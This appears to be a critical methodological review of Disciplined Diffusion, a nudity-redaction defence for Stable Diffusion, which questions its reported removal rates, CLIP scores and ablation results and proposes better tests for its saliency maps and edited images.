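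The main measure of Disciplined Diffusion's performance is the nudity removal rate, which compares NudeNet's counts of exposed body parts with and without the defence. The evaluation used four prompt sets: I2P, two sets called SneakyPrompt (one in ordinary words and one with made-up words), and NSFW-56k, which contains 56,000 sexually explicit prompts. The strongest competitor was SafeGen, which suppresses explicit regions through the generator's self-attention layers. The evaluation also measured how often Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker still judged Disciplined Diffusion's output harmful.

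| Prompt set | Removal, Disciplined Diffusion | Removal, SafeGen | CLIP score, undefended | CLIP score, Disciplined Diffusion | Still harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, ordinary words | 99.5% | 98.2% | 21.77 | 15.23 | 18% |
| SneakyPrompt, made-up words | 98.4% | 98.0% | 20.65 | 14.19 | 20% |
| I2P | 96.7% | 92.7% | 22.39 | 17.20 | 14% |
| NSFW-56k | 99.7% | 99.4% | 25.43–27.56 | 16.82–17.29 | 17% |

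(The checker results come from a separate study of thresholds, which labels the SneakyPrompt sets differently, so the match between those rows is likely but not certain. The figures are for the default threshold. Across all five thresholds they ranged from 14 to 24 per cent.)

Disciplined Diffusion removed more than SafeGen on every set. Its lead was 4 points on I2P but only 0.3 to 1.3 points on the others, and the paper gives no margins of error. The NSFW-56k sample may also be smaller than its name suggests. NudeNet found about 635 exposed breasts in the undefended model's images for that set, which would be very few for 56,000 explicit prompts.

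The removal rates also conflict with the checker's results. On NSFW-56k, NudeNet's count fell by 99.7 per cent, yet the checker still flagged 17 per cent of the images. The checker may be raising false alarms, or NudeNet may be missing some nudity. The checker misses nudity too, removing only 71 to 75 per cent of the exposed parts when Zhang and colleagues used it as a defence. They don't report how many of the undefended model's images the checker flags, so there is no baseline for the 17 per cent.

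A high removal rate doesn't require a good map, since a program that blurred every image completely would score close to 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of each image their masks covered, but the CLIP scores suggest that little of the original picture survived. These scores compare the image with the whole prompt, including its harmless parts, so an edit that removed only the nudity should preserve some similarity. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat a low score on adversarial prompts as a success. Disciplined Diffusion's averages correspond to cosines of 0.14 to 0.17, about the same as Freiberger and colleagues found between random noise and the titles of paintings. This comparison is rough because the texts differ and the CLIP versions may too.

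On harmless COCO captions, the CLIP score was 24.45 with the defence and 24.56 without it. This is weak evidence about the maps, because an image never reaches localisation if its prompt passes the check.

The paper also reports LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and describes the scores as comparisons with the undefended model's output. But the undefended model scores 0.78, when it should score 0 against its own images. Zhang and colleagues probably compared the images with the original COCO photographs. Any generated picture differs greatly from the photograph, so a blurred patch would hardly change the score. All the methods they tested scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

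The only heat maps in the paper are four examples from I2P, with high values over chests and lower bodies. Even if these are sensitivity maps, which is doubtful, heat maps laid over pictures can look more accurate than they are. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, made Grad-CAM maps for networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. For one network, nearly the same blob appeared in the upper-left corner of every wafer. The maps seemed to follow the defects mainly because the wafer showed through the colours.

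### The component ablation

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. They used SneakyPrompt for removal and COCO for harmless images:

| Variant | Removal | CLIP score, SneakyPrompt | CLIP score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check only, blocking flagged prompts | 74.5% | 21.38 | 24.38 |
| Localisation only, on every image | 65.2% | 23.15 | 23.60 |
| Without the network $g$ | 83.2% | 19.67 | 24.10 |
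| Full system | 92.8% | 17.79 | 24.45 |

They conclude that every component contributes, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper.

The localisation-only variant edits every image, while the full system edits only images from flagged prompts. The check flagged 99 per cent of the prompts in both SneakyPrompt sets, so the two variants should treat nearly all the images the same way. The localisation-only variant should therefore remove at least as much nudity as the full system, but it removed 27.6 points less.

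Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts which "do not trigger aggressive attention patterns" escape the edit. But the published algorithm doesn't use attention patterns, and the same prompts would escape in the full system too. There are other possible explanations:

- The localisation-only variant may have used a different reference embedding. If it skipped retrieval as well as scoring, $r$ could not come from the retrieved prompts, and the 65.2 per cent might reflect a worse reference.
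- The full system may include a step that the paper leaves out. A flagged prompt might also change how the model generates the image, which would fit the sample pictures that show no blurring.
- The variants may have run on different prompts or random seeds. With localisation alone, the CLIP score was 23.15, higher than the undefended model's 21.77 in the main results. Blurring part of a picture should normally lower its similarity to the prompt. The ablation has no undefended row that would settle the matter.

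The result for the prompt check alone is just as odd. If the system blocks 99 per cent of the prompts, it should remove about 99 per cent of the nudity. For it to remove only 74.5 per cent, the images that got through would need about 25 times as many exposed parts as the average image. Perhaps this variant used a different threshold and blocked far fewer prompts.

The full system scores 92.8 per cent here but 99.5 per cent in the main results. That leaves 7.2 per cent of the nudity in place here and 0.5 per cent there, a 14-fold difference. At the lower score, Disciplined Diffusion would rank behind SafeGen, which scored 98.2 per cent. A mix-up between the two SneakyPrompt sets can't explain the gap, because the system scored 98.4 per cent on the other set.

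Another experiment fits the figure of 92.8 per cent better than 99.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues combined Disciplined Diffusion with Safe Latent Diffusion at four strengths, and removal rose from 94.8 per cent at the weakest setting to 98.2 per cent at the strongest. Adding the second defence therefore helps at every strength if Disciplined Diffusion alone removes 92.8 per cent, but hurts at every strength if it removes 99.5 per cent. The CLIP scores show the same pattern. This suggests that the two figures come from different versions or samples, though it doesn't prove that 99.5 per cent is wrong.

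The 65.2 per cent figure for localisation alone is the closest thing in the paper to a test of the maps. It needs to be compared with the result of blurring randomly chosen patches, which would also remove some of NudeNet's detections.

### Comparing maps with marked regions

The most direct test is to measure how much the mask overlaps with unsafe areas that people have outlined. Besides intersection over union (IoU), two useful measures are coverage, the share of the outlined areas that the mask covers, and precision, the share of the mask that lies inside them.

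In the invented 4 × 4 example, the mask covers the four central patches. If the marked region consists of three of those patches and one outside the mask, coverage, which matters most for redaction, is 75 per cent. Precision is also 75 per cent, and IoU is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

Coarse patches limit these scores even when the map is right. For a 100 × 100 pixel exposed area centred where four patches meet, the smallest mask that covers it has an IoU of 15 per cent with $N = 4$ and 61 per cent with $N = 8$. A fair test would therefore also report the highest score possible on the same grid.

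Overlap also depends on the threshold, so a poor score could result from Otsu's method rather than the map. To test the map alone, one can mark its top 10, 20 and 30 per cent of patches and measure the coverage at each level.

Bounding boxes from a detector such as NudeNet would take less work to produce than outlines drawn by people. But a box includes background around the body part, and any body part the detector misses would count as safe.

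Suitable images are scarce. For SafeCtrl, Zhang and colleagues measured overlap on cars, faces and horses instead. Hang, He and colleagues (2025) provide a newer, more suitable dataset in *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion*, with the harmful elements annotated in 790 images of drugs, sexual content, violence and extremism. Their system divides an image into objects, uses a vision-language model to rate how harmful each one is, and combines the ratings into a map. It found 85.8 per cent of the annotated elements, with a precision of 78.1 per cent. A noise-based map needs only pixels, so it could be computed for the same images.

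Their drug scenes, unlike nudity, would also test the maps on content that may be unsafe only in combination. A person, a medicine bottle and white powder may each be harmless but suggest drug use together. Noise over any one of them could then lower the score, so the map might mark all three.

The pointing game is a simpler test. Petsiuk and colleagues counted a hit if the highest point of a map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. The accuracy is

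$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

averaged over the types of object. For the classifier VGG16, RISE scored 87 per cent on the photographs of PASCAL VOC but only 51 per cent on COCO. A sensitivity map gives one value per patch, so the centre of the highest patch can serve as its peak.

Pointing accuracy needs a baseline too. If unsafe regions cover 30 per cent of the image area on average, a random point hits 30 per cent of the time. Always choosing the centre will probably score higher, because people usually appear there. Pointing accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the unsafe content a map finds, so a map that finds one nude figure and misses another still scores a hit.

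### Deletion and insertion

A map can mark the right place and still misrepresent what the score depends on. Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a classifier recognises a car by the road under it. A map that highlights the road is faithful to the classifier but matches a box around the car poorly.

Redaction ultimately depends on whether the map highlights the right location, but faithfulness tests help find the cause when it doesn't. Suppose a map wrongly highlights a bed. If covering the bed lowers the similarity, the map is faithful and the error comes from CLIP or the reference embedding. If the similarity doesn't change, the problem is in how the program made the map.

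Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests along with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, scores the image after each step, and plots the score against the share of pixels removed. With a good map, the score falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a large area.

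The two tests fill in the missing pixels differently. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value, because a classifier can often still recognise a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they used blur to avoid sharp edges that might look like an object. On ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while the sliding grey window scored 0.142 and 0.662.

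For a sensitivity map, the program would remove patches and record the CLIP similarity. Since that similarity doesn't fall to 0 even for an empty picture, the curve needs rescaling:

$$s'_k = \frac{s_k - s_{\text{end}}}{s_0 - s_{\text{end}}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity after step $k$, $s_0$ is the similarity of the original and $s_{\text{end}}$ that of the fully covered image. As an invented example, suppose the program removes a quarter of the patches at each of four steps:

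| Order of removal | Similarity after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Area | Area after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest patches first | 0.30, 0.24, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Lowest patches first | 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.24, 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

Without rescaling, the two orders look nearly equal. Rescaling also gives images equal weight. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) points out that an image with an original score of 0.4 has less room to fall than one with a score of 0.9, so it counts for less in an unrescaled average.

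They also show that the result can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. For a photograph of a flamingo, they compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map by removing pixels one at a time. Using a blurred copy of the image as the replacement, instead of a constant colour, reversed which map scored better. Jia and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they compared explanations across several types of network.

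A deletion test should use several fills, not just latent noise, and check whether the ranking holds across them. The program chose its top patches because noise there lowered the CLIP similarity, so a test using noise alone would favour the map even if the similarity fell only because the noise damaged the image.

### Controls

Even a good result on these tests can have causes other than a correct map. Six controls would help to rule them out:

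| Control | Expected result if the map is right | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks of equal area | They remove much less unsafe content | Any blur of that size would have worked |
| Inverted mask, blurring everything else | The unsafe content stays visible | The mask misses the content, or the score falls after any large blur |
| Fresh noise seeds | The same patches stand out | The peaks are due to chance |
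| Unrelated reference embedding | Different patches stand out | The map shows where noise has the most effect, whatever the concept |
| Safe images | Small drops and an empty mask | The method finds something to blur in every picture |
| A judge other than CLIP | It also finds less unsafe content after the edit | The edit improved only the score that guided it |

The random masks should have the same shape and area as the real one, because scattered patches hide a figure less well than one solid block. Shifting the real mask to random positions preserves both. If the real mask removes 65 per cent of the exposed parts and the shifted ones remove 40 per cent on average, the mask's position accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. A mask fixed in the middle of every image would be a stronger baseline.

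Fresh seeds matter because choosing the highest patches favours those that scored high by chance. Suppose a 4 × 4 map contains only random variation, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The four highest patches will still show an average drop of about 0.012. With new noise, the expected drop in those patches is 0.

Maps can vary randomly from run to run even with a lot of computation. Brunke and colleagues made three RISE maps for each of 1,000 photographs, each map from 32,768 new masks. By their criterion, the three maps agreed for only 389 photographs. The maps disagreed for a photograph of several goldfish, and Brunke and colleagues suggest this was because at least one fish was nearly always visible with half of the image covered. Covering more of the image made the maps agree. But agreement doesn't prove that a map is right, since a patch where the decoder amplifies noise will stand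 out in every map.

One test is to compare the nudity map with a map for an unrelated reference, such as "bicycle" for a picture without a bicycle. If the two look alike, the first map isn't specific to nudity. The reference $r$ in Disciplined Diffusion comes from the output space of $g$, so replacing it with a random vector would test whether $r$ is meaningful in the embedding space of CLIP's image encoder.

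The safe images should resemble the unsafe ones, with clothed people in similar poses and settings. They should also include harmless pictures from flagged prompts, since those are the ones the system would edit. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of control for their attention method, comparing its highest scores on images of the target concept with its highest scores on unrelated COCO images.

### Judging the edited image

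A CLIP score is a poor test of an edit that CLIP guided. Suppose CLIP mistakes a pink cushion for skin. The map marks the cushion, the program blurs it, and the image's CLIP similarity to the unsafe concept falls. The lower similarity suggests that the edit worked, although the nude figure beside the cushion is still visible. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also uses CLIP image embeddings, so it may make the same mistake.

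NudeNet doesn't depend on CLIP, but it makes errors in both directions. In the ASCG paper, Kil and colleagues show that it flags swimwear and sports clothes as nudity, and that it rates images as safe when strong steering has reduced them to meaningless noise, because there is no body left to detect. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, report that Q16, another common classifier, also rates such images as safe.

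To replace NudeNet, the ASCG study used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to sort images into four classes: safe, partly explicit, fully explicit, and not relevant to the prompt. The last class catches ruined images. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged only 11 per cent of the images from RECE, a method that edits the generator's weights, but Qwen3-VL judged 46 per cent of RECE's images irrelevant.

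Whether ASCG appears to work also depends on the judge. On the UnlearnDiff prompts, NudeNet flagged 70 per cent of ASCG's images, compared with 64 per cent of the undefended model's. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, ASCG raised the success rate from 56 to 89 per cent. That rate counts partly explicit images as successes, which favours ASCG. On Ring-A-Bell, ASCG scored 84 per cent and SAFREE, a rival method, scored 77 per cent, but when only fully safe images were counted, ASCG scored 39 per cent and SAFREE 58 per cent. Kil and colleagues say that Qwen3-VL matches human judgement better than NudeNet does, but they don't report how often it agrees with people.

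Vision-language models can recognise a hazard and still classify the image as safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, on 60 pairs of one safe and one unsafe image. The model detected the relevant details of both images in 51 pairs but classified both correctly in only 28. A judge may therefore be more reliable when asked a concrete question, such as whether a bare breast is visible, than when asked whether an image is safe.

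*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges images by combining a vision-language model's answers to two questions with NudeNet's confidence score. It counts an image as nude only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. In one set of 118 cases, NudeNet alone flagged 36 as nude, while this stricter judge flagged none. NudeNet had flagged male torsos, armour, puppets and blur that resembled censorship.

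The stricter judge misses some nudity, which is more dangerous for redaction than raising false alarms. On the 83 labelled images that Xiang and colleagues used to set its thresholds, it raised no false alarms but found only 15 of the 19 nude ones. With so few examples, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 91 per cent.

If Disciplined Diffusion blurs nearly every image in these tests, NudeNet's reaction to blur should produce some false detections in the blurred areas. A removal rate of 99.7 per cent allows for few of them, which is another hint that the tested edit may not have been a blur.

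NudeNet's settings also affect the count. Xiang and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.45 when they reported NudeNet results alone, while *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) used 0.6 and counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. Zhang and colleagues give no threshold and also count bellies, so part of their removal rate may come from covering bellies.

Automatic detectors can be good enough for comparing methods that differ greatly. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five people labelled 2,000 images for each of ten methods, and their labels supported the same overall conclusion as the detectors. But a lead of 0.3 points, like Disciplined Diffusion's over SafeGen on NSFW-56k, is much too small to establish with NudeNet.
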